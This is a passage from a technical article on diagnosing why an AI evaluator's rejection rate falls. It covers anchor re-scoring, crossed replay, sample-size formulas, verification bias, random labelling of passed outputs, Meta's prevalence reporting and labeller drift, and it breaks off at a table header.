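The product built around a model can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces later complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the model's weights had not changed and that the first change concerned reasoning effort. The complaints were all about Claude's own work, but an evaluator running on the affected software could also have changed while its model name stayed the same.

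*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers to re-run a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change. For long studies, it also suggests scheduled checks, for example every quarter, which matter because some updates are unannounced. An evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs every day probably needs checking more often than once a quarter.

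### Two alarms and a guard window

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a system that continuously re-scores anchors. A cheap evaluator scores every output, and a stronger, more expensive one scores a sample. When the strong evaluator's scores fall, the system is designed to determine whether the product has got worse or the evaluator has become harsher.

In the main configuration, the strong evaluator re-scores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, after every fifth output. The system measures the gap between the new score and the human rating and compares it with the average gap at the start. It applies the kind of anytime-valid test described in the section on charting, betting separately that scoring on each criterion has become more lenient or harsher. The anchor alarm sounds when the winnings from any of these bets pass a set threshold, and the chance that it ever sounds falsely is at most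 10%.

A second alarm monitors current outputs and sounds when their scores drop. Li's rule attributes the change to the product if only this alarm sounds, and to the evaluator if only the anchor alarm sounds. But a harsher evaluator also lowers the scores of current outputs, so both alarms may sound, and the one on current outputs may sound first. The rule therefore allows a guard window, a set number of further outputs in which the anchor alarm can still sound. If it does, the rule attributes the change to the evaluator, and otherwise to the product.

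Li built simulated streams from two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change began at item 300. Li ran each condition with 60 random seeds. One change was a real switch of the evaluator's model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The other kept the same model but used a stricter prompt that told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work.

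| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected, 200 anchors, one re-scored every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New model detected, 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt wrongly attributed to the product, guard window of 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| The same, window of 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| The same, window of 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

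The new model raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so detecting the change took many anchor judgments. On HelpSteer2, the median delay before detection was 498 items, or about 100 anchor judgments. The sparser schedule allowed only about 45 anchor judgments in the 900 items after the change, which helps explain why it detected just 7% of cases.

With the longest guard window, the rule correctly attributed the change to the evaluator's stricter prompt in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and in all 120 TL;DR runs. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but Li still counts "evaluator" as the correct answer because the other alarm is unreliable once the evaluator has changed. Finding that the evaluator changed therefore does not rule out a decline in the product, and the team still has to check the outputs with an evaluator it trusts.

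Sparse anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In another test, Li artificially lowered the evaluator's scores and used 50 anchors, re-scoring one every 20 items. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which only the evaluator had changed. Re-scoring more often avoids this but costs more. The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong evaluator judge everything, and the anchors accounted for about 20 percentage points of that.

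Li also compared the anytime-valid test with two older methods, using the same anchor judgments. A rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry standard, checks recent gaps against the baseline at the 5% level each time a new judgment arrives. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. A Page–Hinkley test, the relative of the CUSUM mentioned earlier, raised false alarms on only 8% and 3%, after Li had calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams. But it detected the new model in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs. The anytime-valid test had a 3% false-alarm rate on both datasets and detected 97% and 83%. (The 97% is 58 of 60 runs, apparently because this comparison leaves out two that had already raised a false alarm before the change.)

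The anytime-valid test performed strongly, but every simulated change was abrupt. An evaluator that becomes lenient gradually could be harder to detect.

### A falling rejection rate needs a test in the other direction

Li's monitor tests only for a decline in quality, whereas a falling rejection rate looks like an improvement. A more lenient evaluator raises scores, so it cannot set off the alarm. The monitor did not attribute the more lenient model's effect to the product in any of Li's runs, but Li acknowledges that this is partly because the monitor tests in only one direction.

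A team whose rejection rate is falling would need an alarm for apparent improvement. A lenient evaluator could also trigger this alarm, so the team would need the same guard window before crediting the producer. The anchor test needs no change because it already detects shifts in both directions. Li did not test this reversed version, and the error rates in the table may not apply to it.

Target's system raises a "suspicious rise" alert when the mean score is at least 2 points above its average for the past week. Nesen and colleagues reason that a sudden improvement in a stable system is more likely to be a data problem than a real gain. The system's other checks, including the one for gradual change, detect only falling scores and rising alert rates, so a slow decline in alerts would trigger nothing. The thresholds are initial guesses, and the team has not yet measured how often they cause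 false alarms. The team intends these checks to complement the re-scoring of a fixed set.

### Crossed replay

Anchor results show whether the evaluator has changed, but they may not show how much of the fall that change explains, because an anchor set usually contains far more defects than ordinary work. A crossed replay measures this directly and needs no labels. The team has both the old and the new evaluator judge the same two batches of outputs, one from before the fall and one from after it.

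Suppose both systems changed. The producer now makes 60 defects per 1,000 outputs instead of 100. The evaluator's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%, and it wrongly rejects about 2.6% of sound outputs instead of 4%. The replay would then give these rejections per 1,000 outputs:

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 116 | 86 |
| New evaluator | 83 | 60 |

Each column compares the two evaluators on the same outputs. Changing the evaluator removes 33 rejections from the old outputs and 26 from the new ones. Each row compares the two sets of outputs under the same evaluator. Changing the outputs removes 30 rejections with the old evaluator and 23 with the new one. Adding 33 and 30 gives 63, more than the actual fall of 56, because a lenient evaluator makes less difference when there are fewer defects to miss. It's reasonable to conclude that each change explains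 roughly half the fall, but a more exact split would depend on which change the team counted first.

If only the evaluator has changed, both columns of the table fall from 116 to 60, and if only the outputs have changed, both rows do. Both rows fall this way whether the outputs have improved or adapted, because the old evaluator misses the new kind of defect just as the current one does.

The old evaluator may no longer be available, since providers retire models. A team that has kept its old outputs can still do most of the analysis by running the new evaluator on them. It already knows that the old evaluator rejected 116 of the old outputs and that the new one rejected 60 of the current outputs. The new evaluator rejects 83 of the old outputs, so of the 56 fewer rejections, 33 are due to the change in evaluator and 23 to the change in outputs.

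Comparing two evaluators on the same outputs is also fairly precise. If both judge the same 1,000 outputs, and the new evaluator passes 33 that the old one rejected and rejects none that the old one passed, the standard error of the difference is about 6 rejections. It would be about 13 if each evaluator had judged a different random batch of 1,000. Comparing old and new outputs is less precise unless both producers worked on the same tasks. Using the same tasks also prevents a change in the task mix from affecting the result.

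Nesen and colleagues tested both a change to the evaluator and a change to the outputs, but on different data, so their figures can't be combined in a single table. They tested rewritten evaluator instructions on nearly the same labelled recommendations as the original instructions. They then held the evaluator fixed and used it to score an old and a new algorithm's recommendations for the same 99 products. The alert rate fell from 41.6% with the old algorithm to 9.8% with the new one. However, the evaluator's alerts had prompted the redesign, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the new algorithm fits the evaluator's criteria better than it fits shoppers' needs.

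### How many known-bad outputs a set needs

The size of an anchor set depends on the smallest loss of sensitivity that the team wants to detect. Let p₀ be the evaluator's usual sensitivity and p₁ the lower value. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the loss, the number of defective outputs needed is about

**n = [(1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²**

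| Fall in sensitivity | Defective outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 80% to 42% | 12 |
| 80% to 60% | 42 |
| 80% to 70% | 156 |
| 80% to 75% | 589 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of outputs needed when the set is small. An exact calculation for the first row gives 14 outputs, with an alarm if the evaluator catches eight or fewer. The lenient evaluator in case B is therefore easy to detect, but detecting a loss of a few percentage points requires hundreds of known defects. These figures apply to each kind of defect the team wants to monitor separately.

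These figures also apply to a single test. A team that tests every week needs a stricter threshold or an anytime-valid test like Li's. If the chance of a false alarm in each test is one in a thousand, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes 333 defective outputs instead of 156.

The number of sound anchors needs its own calculation. A fall in the false rejection rate from 4% to 2% would remove 18 rejections per 1,000 outputs at baseline, but reliably detecting it takes about 630 sound anchors. You would probably miss this change with a set of mostly defects, even though it could account for a third of the fall in the worked example.

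Comparing old and new verdicts on the same anchors often reduces the number required. If the new evaluator misses 10% of the defects that it used to catch and gains none, about 82 anchors are enough to detect the fall from 80% to 70%. If it misses 15% and gains 5%, the number is back up to about 168. (These percentages are shares of all the defective anchors.)

Some verdicts also differ between runs of the same evaluator. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% dropped out of it. Judging from their figures, running the same version twice would have displaced about 25%. A team should therefore run the old evaluator on the anchors at least twice, to learn how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

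If 10% of outputs are defective, people have to label about 1,560 random outputs to find 156 defects. Collecting outputs that caused incidents or that the evaluator rejected takes less labelling, but both methods favour defects that people or the evaluator have already found. If the anchor set comes entirely from past rejections, the evaluator caught every defect in it the first time, some by luck, so it will miss a few on the next run even if it has not changed. The team can correct for this by re-scoring the whole set once and using the new result as the baseline.

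Zhang and Yang propose a cheaper audit of about 200 evaluator calls, and their tests suggest that 24 well-chosen anchors can be enough for an evaluator that is working normally. The audit is meant to help a team choose among three responses to a new version of the evaluator. If the scores no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones, the team should not use the new version. If the ranking has changed more than it would between two runs of the old version, the team should re-score the items. If the scores have only shifted up or down, adjusting the scale is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two further pairs of models. The audit seems a sensible check before switching versions, but 24 anchors could not detect a modest loss of sensitivity.

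### Precedents in laboratories and airports

Clinical laboratories have used the same idea for decades. They test control samples with known values alongside patients' blood, usually every day. In 1950, Stanley Levey and E. R. Jennings adapted Shewhart's control charts to plot the results. If a control reading moves outside its limits, the laboratory investigates the instrument and its chemicals, regardless of the mix of patients that day.

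Control samples do not always behave like patients' samples. Manufacturers process them to last for months, which can change how they react in a test. When a laboratory starts a new batch of chemicals, the controls' results may shift while patients' results stay the same, or the reverse. Laboratory scientists call a control "commutable" if it responds as patients' samples do. Laboratories can also test some patients' samples with both the old and the new batch, which is one column of a crossed replay.

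Anchor sets can also misstate the shift between evaluator versions. Zhang and Yang compared results from 48 anchors, half of which they had selected or constructed as clearly clean or clearly flawed, with results from a larger pool of proposals. The anchors overstated the shift from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 (0.30 standard deviations, against 0.11 in the pool) and understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (0.45, against 0.73). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the pool. Anchors drawn at random from ordinary outputs are less likely to misstate the shift, although they contain fewer defects.

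Airports test their baggage screeners during normal work. Software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then notifies the screener that the threat was not real. This lets the airport estimate what share of threats each screener catches, because real bombs are too rare to measure it. Screeners don't know in advance which bags are tests, so they can't take special care over them.

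An AI evaluator should likewise receive labelled outputs mixed in with live ones, in the same format. An old date or outdated software version could make the labelled outputs stand out. Airports also have to replace their test images, because screeners come to recognise ones they have seen before.

Adding test images also makes threats more common, which may affect performance. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching images missed targets far more often when targets were rare. An evaluator that judges each output in a separate call gets no information about how common defects are. But if it judges outputs in batches, or has access to earlier ones, a batch with many defective labelled outputs might make it stricter than it is in ordinary work.

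### When the anchors stop being a good guide

Anchors become less useful as the work changes. After a year, the producer may be handling different tasks, working in a different style and making different mistakes. The labels can become outdated too. If a company tightens its security policy, an evaluator that follows the new policy should reject some anchors that people labelled as sound under the old one. The anchor test would correctly show a change in the evaluator, but that change would be an improvement. Li recommends periodically refreshing the anchors and labelling them by the current standard (labellers' standards can drift as well). It helps to have the same evaluator judge both the old and new sets at the changeover, so that a change in the anchors doesn't look like a change in the evaluator.

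Anchors may also leak into the training data of a later model. Zhang and Yang tested whether the evaluators recognised their proposals, which came from conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 correctly identified 29%, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The two versions' scores also differed more on the recognised proposals, but these were older and of higher quality, so recognition may not be the cause. Recognition also does not prove that a proposal was in the training data. Still, an evaluator that has learned the right answers for the anchors could keep doing well on them while missing more defects elsewhere. Anchors from private work are safer than public ones, and regularly replacing some limits the damage if any leak.

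The most serious limitation is that an anchor set cannot show when an unchanged evaluator fails on new kinds of output. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call it "judge drift" when an unchanged evaluator agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Anchors can detect only evaluator drift as defined here, which is almost the opposite because the same outputs receive different verdicts.

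Kleinkop and colleagues studied the problem using conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. People had rated the conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and each evaluator predicted the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Each evaluator scored a stream of 500 conversation turns, while an automatic method revised its prompt at six scheduled points using the human ratings so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings in the stream. The prompt stayed the same from turn 164 to turn 265, so the same evaluator scored the turns just before and after the shift.

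The researchers tested six tuning methods on each of two models and compared each with the untuned prompt. Before the shift, the tuned prompts were generally more accurate. Immediately after it, their advantage shrank in all twelve combinations, and some runs did worse than the untuned prompt. In the most extreme case, the median error on one type of stream rose from 0.36 points before the shift to 1.10 just after it. The error rose again to 1.33 after the next scheduled revision, then fell to 0.44 after the final one.

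Judging by the figures, the untuned prompt's error fell slightly at the same shift, so the new cases were probably not harder in themselves. More likely, the tuning had fitted the evaluator too closely to earlier cases, although Kleinkop and colleagues do not claim to have established this. The experiment used only three streams of each type, and the evaluator immediately received a human rating for every turn, which few real systems could provide. The experiment also changed the mix of ratings without introducing a new kind of defect, so it is only a rough parallel to adaptation.

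Anchors taken from the first 214 turns would have shown no change in the evaluator at turn 215, because there was none. The anchors also show no change in case C, because they contain only the familiar kinds of defect. Someone has to label outputs from after the change to discover the new kind.

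## Labelling a random sample of the outputs that passed

People have to label outputs that passed as well as those that were rejected, because they cannot find the defects the evaluator missed by reviewing rejections alone. Teams that pay people to label outputs often start with the rejections because the evaluator has already picked them out, there are few of them, and a developer may have to read each one anyway.

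### Partial verification

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They judge a screening test against a "gold standard", such as a biopsy, that they trust to show whether a patient has the disease. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA level is above some threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that if only positive cases get the gold standard, the test's sensitivity comes out too high and its specificity too low.

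Pooling the labels distorts an evaluator's figures in the same way. Suppose that at baseline a team labels all 116 rejections and a random sample of 88 of the 884 passed outputs, and finds 2 defects in the sample. If the team pools the 204 labels, the evaluator appears to have caught 80 of 82 defects, a sensitivity of 98% when the true figure is 80%. It also appears to have passed only 86 of 122 sound outputs, a specificity of 70% when the true figure is 96%.

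In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that became widely used. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction uses the proportions found among verified cases to calculate how many unverified cases have the disease. Here, 2 defects in the 88 labelled passes scale up to about 20 in all 884 passes, which brings sensitivity back to 80 in 100 and specificity to 864 in 900.

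The correction works only if, among outputs with the same verdict, defective ones were no more likely to be checked than sound ones. Choosing which outputs to check at random guarantees this. Checking the ones customers complain about breaks the condition, because customers are more likely to complain about defective outputs.

The correction is also unreliable when the sample is small. With 88 labels, there is about a 13% chance of finding no defects, which would put the evaluator's estimated sensitivity at 100%, and a 14% chance of finding four or more, which would put it at 67% or lower. The simulation study similarly found that the standard corrections for medical tests are inadequate when there are few false negatives. Fixing this requires labelling more of the passed outputs.

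Researchers can easily overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 diagnostic studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias and their authors had not recognised it. Another review, of 112 studies in major medical journals, found the bias in 54%.

A related mistake is to treat a passed output as sound because nobody complained about it. The radiology paper calls this differential verification, where positive and negative cases are checked against different standards. In its example, a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the gold-standard test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of an embolism. That may be reasonable for an embolism, but many faults in AI outputs never come to light. Checking positives against a better standard than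 negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are.

### Drawing the sample

The team needs a complete list of the outputs that passed and a random sample from it. The sampling should not depend on the evaluator's confidence. Labelling only the lowest-confidence passes would miss any defect that the evaluator passed with full confidence, even though it would probably find more defects per hour of work. The new defects in case C could easily be ones that passed with full confidence.

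Labellers also should not see the evaluator's verdicts, scores or comments, because someone who knows that an output passed may look at it less carefully. The sample should include some rejections, say 50 with every 300 passes, because labellers will soon work it out if every output passed. Labelling the rejections also shows how many of them are justified.

A random sample can give some outputs a higher chance of being drawn than others, as long as the team knows each output's chance and none is zero. Suppose that in case B, 200 of the 940 passed outputs involve payments or security, and these contain 40 of the 58 missed defects. The team labels 150 of these risky outputs and finds 30 defects, then labels 150 of the other 740 and finds 4. The raw share of defects in the sample is 34 in 300, or 11.3%, almost double the true escape rate of 6.2%. But each risky output in the sample stands for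 1.33 outputs (200/150), and each of the others stands for 4.93 (740/150). With those weights, the estimate is about 60 defects in 940, or 6.4%.

The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a plain random sample of 300. This modest gain would be larger if the defects were more concentrated. Oversampling can also make the estimate less precise. If the team had labelled only 10 of the 740 routine outputs, each defect found among them would have counted as 74, and finding just one by chance would have more than doubled the estimate.

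*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that takes this further. Each day the system draws a sample, using a machine-learning model to make content that is widely seen or looks risky more likely to be selected, and then weights the results to keep the estimates unbiased. A language model labels the sample, and the team checks that model against trusted labels. Labelling with a model makes daily measurement affordable, but it is riskier when the aim is to check an AI evaluator, because the labelling model may miss the same defects as the evaluator.

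A sample drawn this way from current work is a holdout sample only while nobody uses it for tuning. Developers will want to learn from the missed defects, but once they have edited the evaluator's instructions to catch them, its results on those outputs will look better than its results on new ones. The simplest policy is to draw a fresh sample each period, count the defects, and only then give the labelled outputs to the developers.

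### What 300 labels can reveal

Suppose the team labels 300 passed outputs, drawn from a stream much larger than that. The table shows how many defects it should find.

| Case | Escape rate | Defects expected in 300 passed outputs | Range covering about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.3% | 7 | 2 to 12 |
| A: better outputs | 0.5% | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| B: more lenient evaluator | 6.2% | 19 | 11 to 27 |
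| C: adaptation | 8.1% | 24 | 15 to 34 |

Even 100 labels would usually be enough to tell better outputs from the other two cases, since the expected number of defects would be about 0.5 for better outputs, 6 for leniency and 8 for adaptation. The count alone can't separate leniency from adaptation, but the labellers' descriptions of the defects may help. Under adaptation, about 23 of the 24 defects would be of the new kind, whereas under leniency all 19 would be familiar.

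Showing that the outputs have improved on the baseline is harder, because the baseline escape rate must also be estimated from a sample. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change, the team would need about 780 labels from before the rejection rate fell and 780 from after. Detecting the deterioration in case B takes about 450 labels from each period, and in case C about 240. A team that didn't label its passed outputs before the fall can still label them later if it kept them.

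Labellers may find no defects in a sample even when some passed outputs are defective. If a share p of passed outputs is defective, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no defects in 300 passed outputs is therefore consistent with an escape rate of up to about 1%, or 9 missed defects in every 940 passed outputs. In case A, where 5 defects get through, about one in five samples of 300 would contain none of them.

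By the same rule, the team has to label about 3/p passed outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a defect that affects a share p of them. That is 60 outputs for a defect that affects 1 in 20, and 3,000 for one that affects 1 in 1,000. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find very rare defects, however serious they are.

### A gate that rejected nothing

*Catching One in Five* shows how much reviewing a sample of passed outputs can reveal. The company Lumivate tested a food and drink ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore, using software-generated conversations in English and Mandarin with five to nine customer turns each. The agent's automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but an analyst who read the full transcripts and the agent's actions confirmed 23 defects. In an overlapping batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems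 that human review had identified.

Zhang and colleagues read the notes written by the language model that judged the agent. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the contents of the customer's cart or the step at which the customer confirms an order. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through and then asks to confirm the order, so the agent ought to check what is already in the cart. The judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice.

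None of this affected the gate, which did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. Among the conversations where the agent did respond, the judge wrote a note about quality in 144, and the gate passed all 144.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects and that the system then discards its findings. They seem right that the findings are discarded, but it is less certain that the judge detects the defects. They sorted its notes by keyword and didn't match individual notes with confirmed defects. The notes flagged a possible bug in 57% of conversations, whereas two people who labelled a sample of 80 without seeing the notes flagged 19% and 11%. Many of the notes may therefore be false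 alarms, and connecting them to the gate could have raised the rejection rate from zero to a level that was far too high.

The study is also limited to one company's agent and one brand, and its test conversations were deliberately weighted toward the complicated orders that the gate handles worst. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. Because the counts are small, the gate's true catch rate could be as high as 14% for such defects and 55% for the nine recurring problems. The "one in five" in the title refers to recurring problems pooled across batches, while the figure of zero refers to individual defects, so the two figures measure different things.

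Even so, a small random sample would probably have exposed the failure. If 11% of the conversations had a defect, the lower of the two labellers' figures, reading 27 random ones would have had about a 95% chance of revealing at least one. The rejection rate could not have revealed the defects, however many conversations the gate checked. As Zhang and colleagues point out, no correction formula can recover a defect rate from a gate that never rejects anything for quality.

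### Content moderation as a working precedent

Social media companies have used this design for years. Meta removes content that breaks its rules from Facebook and Instagram, mostly by automated means. For each type of violation, it reports how much content it acted on, which resembles an evaluator's count of rejections. It also reports prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that were of violating content, which measures what got through.

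Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having people label the content in them. For some violations, it samples more heavily where they are more common, which might be in Groups rather than Feed. It publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit when violations are too rare for a range. An upper limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, for example, means that at most 4 in every 10,000 views were of terrorist propaganda. Counting views gives more weight to content that more people saw. A team could similarly weight its escape rate by how many people use each output, if that number varies greatly.

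Meta reports a range of 0.07% to 0.08%. Plain random sampling would take more than a million labels to reach that precision, which helps explain the oversampling. Most teams with an AI evaluator are looking for far more common defects.

Facebook (2021) explained why it preferred prevalence to the share of removed hate speech that its systems had found before any user reported it. That share had passed 97%, but it did not count the hate speech that the company missed. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than 97% of them before anyone reported them. These figures also leave out the content that Meta missed.

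In early 2025, after Meta relaxed its policies to allow more speech, the company removed less content overall, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes. It attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its efforts to reduce those mistakes. A more lenient evaluator produces the same pattern of fewer removals, fewer wrongful removals and more misses. Someone who saw only the drop in removals could have concluded that users were behaving better.

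In the latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. On Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events. About 91% of removals on Facebook were correct, but that figure comes from checking content Meta had acted on, so it misses violations Meta didn't act on, just as a review of an evaluator's rejections misses bad outputs that passed.

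### When the labellers' standard moves

Several changes in Meta's prevalence figures came from changes in how people labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to training that helped labellers recognise violations more accurately. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes most of that quarter's increases to better training and new review procedures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for the following quarter's rise in adult nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

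According to the published ranges, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, but some of that increase is due to how people labelled it. Meta also announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. Meta may therefore have changed how it measures prevalence during the same months in which it says AI enforcement reduced nudity.

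Meta knew about these changes because it had made them, but standards can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports such a shift on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can prefer either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

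Over the whole period, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both years, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, it was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models had improved enough that an average one from the end of the period would be expected to beat an average one from the start about 78% of the time. Better answers and harsher voting had roughly cancelled out, so anyone watching only the site-wide share would have concluded that the models had not improved.

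A change in who was voting explains part of this at most. The same voters, as far as their network addresses identify them, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote the later they arrived. But voters' comparisons between the two answers held up much better. In 2024, when visitors preferred one answer, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. (The share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.)

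The evidence that the verdicts shifted is strong, but the evidence for why is weaker. Controlling for the recorded language, topic and difficulty labels barely changed the result, but the public data doesn't include the prompts or answers, so people may have asked harder questions in ways those labels don't capture. The average quality of the models also rose at an almost constant rate over time, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu cannot show that people became pickier because they had experienced better AI. The voters were volunteers with no written standard, and the standards of trained labellers with clear instructions may well drift less.

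A small shift towards strictness in labelling can hide a real improvement. In case A, 300 passed outputs contain about 2 defects by the old standard. If labellers now mark as defective another 2% of outputs that they would once have accepted, they will find 6 more, or 8 in total. The baseline sample had 7, so the escape rate would seem unchanged. For a team whose rejection rate is falling, a shift towards leniency is more dangerous than one towards strictness. The reviewers of AI-written code described earlier seem to have begun approving out of habit. If labellers did the same, the measured escape rate would fall along with the rejection rate and appear to confirm that the outputs were better.

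To correct for a change in the labelling standard, a team can have people relabel old outputs mixed with new ones, without knowing which are which. Suppose the team mixes the 300 baseline outputs with 300 current ones and removes dates, version numbers and earlier labels. If labellers now find 13 defects in the old outputs, where they once found 7, the standard has become stricter. If they find 8 in the current outputs, the fair comparison is between 13 and 8, which points to an improvement, although the team would need more labels to be confident of it. It helps to give the old outputs to people who have not seen them before, since a labeller may remember an earlier decision.

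Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a version of this correction. They estimated the month-by-month change in harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that fixed prompts with fixed answers would make a better reference than fixed models, which still receive new prompts. They also advise against removing every shift, because people's needs may really have risen. A team that suspects this can report the escape rate under both the old standard and the current one.

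Labellers can also compare two outputs for the same task, one from before the rejection rate fell and one from after, and choose the better one. These comparisons seem less prone to drift, but they cannot be used to estimate an escape rate, because the better of two outputs may still be defective.

### When labellers disagree

Zhang and colleagues' two blind labellers show how much the measured defect rate depends on who does the labelling. One flagged 15 of the 80 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 flagged by both. They still agreed on 90% of the conversations, because neither flagged most of them. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.61. The measured defect rate would be 19% using only the first labeller, 11% using only the second, 10% if both had to flag a conversation, and 20% if either flag was enough. A team that replaced the first labeller with the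 second would see the rate fall by 40% with no change in the agent.

A team has to choose its rule for settling disagreements between labellers in advance and use the same rule before and after the rejection rate falls. Meta may assign two people to a sample, with a third as tiebreaker. But majority voting still misses defects that most labellers miss. According to Zhang and colleagues, in seven of the eight disagreements one labeller had caught a real defect that the other had overlooked. For defects that are easy to miss but obvious once pointed out, it probably works better to have the labellers discuss the disagreement and to record their original labels as well.

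Labellers can also report defects that aren't there, and these false reports matter most when real defects are rare. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of sound outputs as defective, they will report about 3 false defects in 300 passed outputs, which is more than the 2 real ones in case A. Having a second person check every reported defect removes many of these. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second stage that tried to refute each one confirmed 85.

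A team that double-checks only the defects its labellers report repeats the error of partial verification. It will correct the labellers' false alarms but not their oversights, so its estimate of the escape rate will be too low. To estimate the oversights, the team also needs a second labeller to read a random sample of the outputs that the first labeller called sound.

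## Estimating the defect rate from verdicts and a small labelled sample

The escape rate measures how many defects get through, but it depends on the evaluator as well as the producer. To tell whether the producer has improved, a team needs the defect rate among all judged outputs. Labelling a random sample is enough to estimate it, but statisticians have several methods that can give a more precise estimate by combining a few labels with the verdicts the evaluator has already given on every output. Each method assumes that something stays constant, and that assumption may not hold when the rejection rate has just fallen.

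### Solving the identity for the defect rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It rearranges the identity from the first section. If r is the rejection rate and d the defect rate, collecting the terms that contain d gives

r = (1 − specificity) + d × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for d gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

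**d = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The numerator is the observed rejection rate minus the rate expected if every output were sound. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it undoes the shrinkage that an imperfect evaluator causes.

At baseline, sensitivity is 80% and specificity 96%, so a rejection rate of 11.6% gives (0.116 − 0.04) / 0.76, or 10%, which is correct. A rejection rate of 6.0% gives 0.02 / 0.76, or 2.6%. This is correct if the outputs have improved, but under leniency or adaptation the true figure is still 10%. The result depends on where the error rates come from:

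| Case | True defect rate | With baseline error rates | With error rates from re-scored anchors | With true current error rates |
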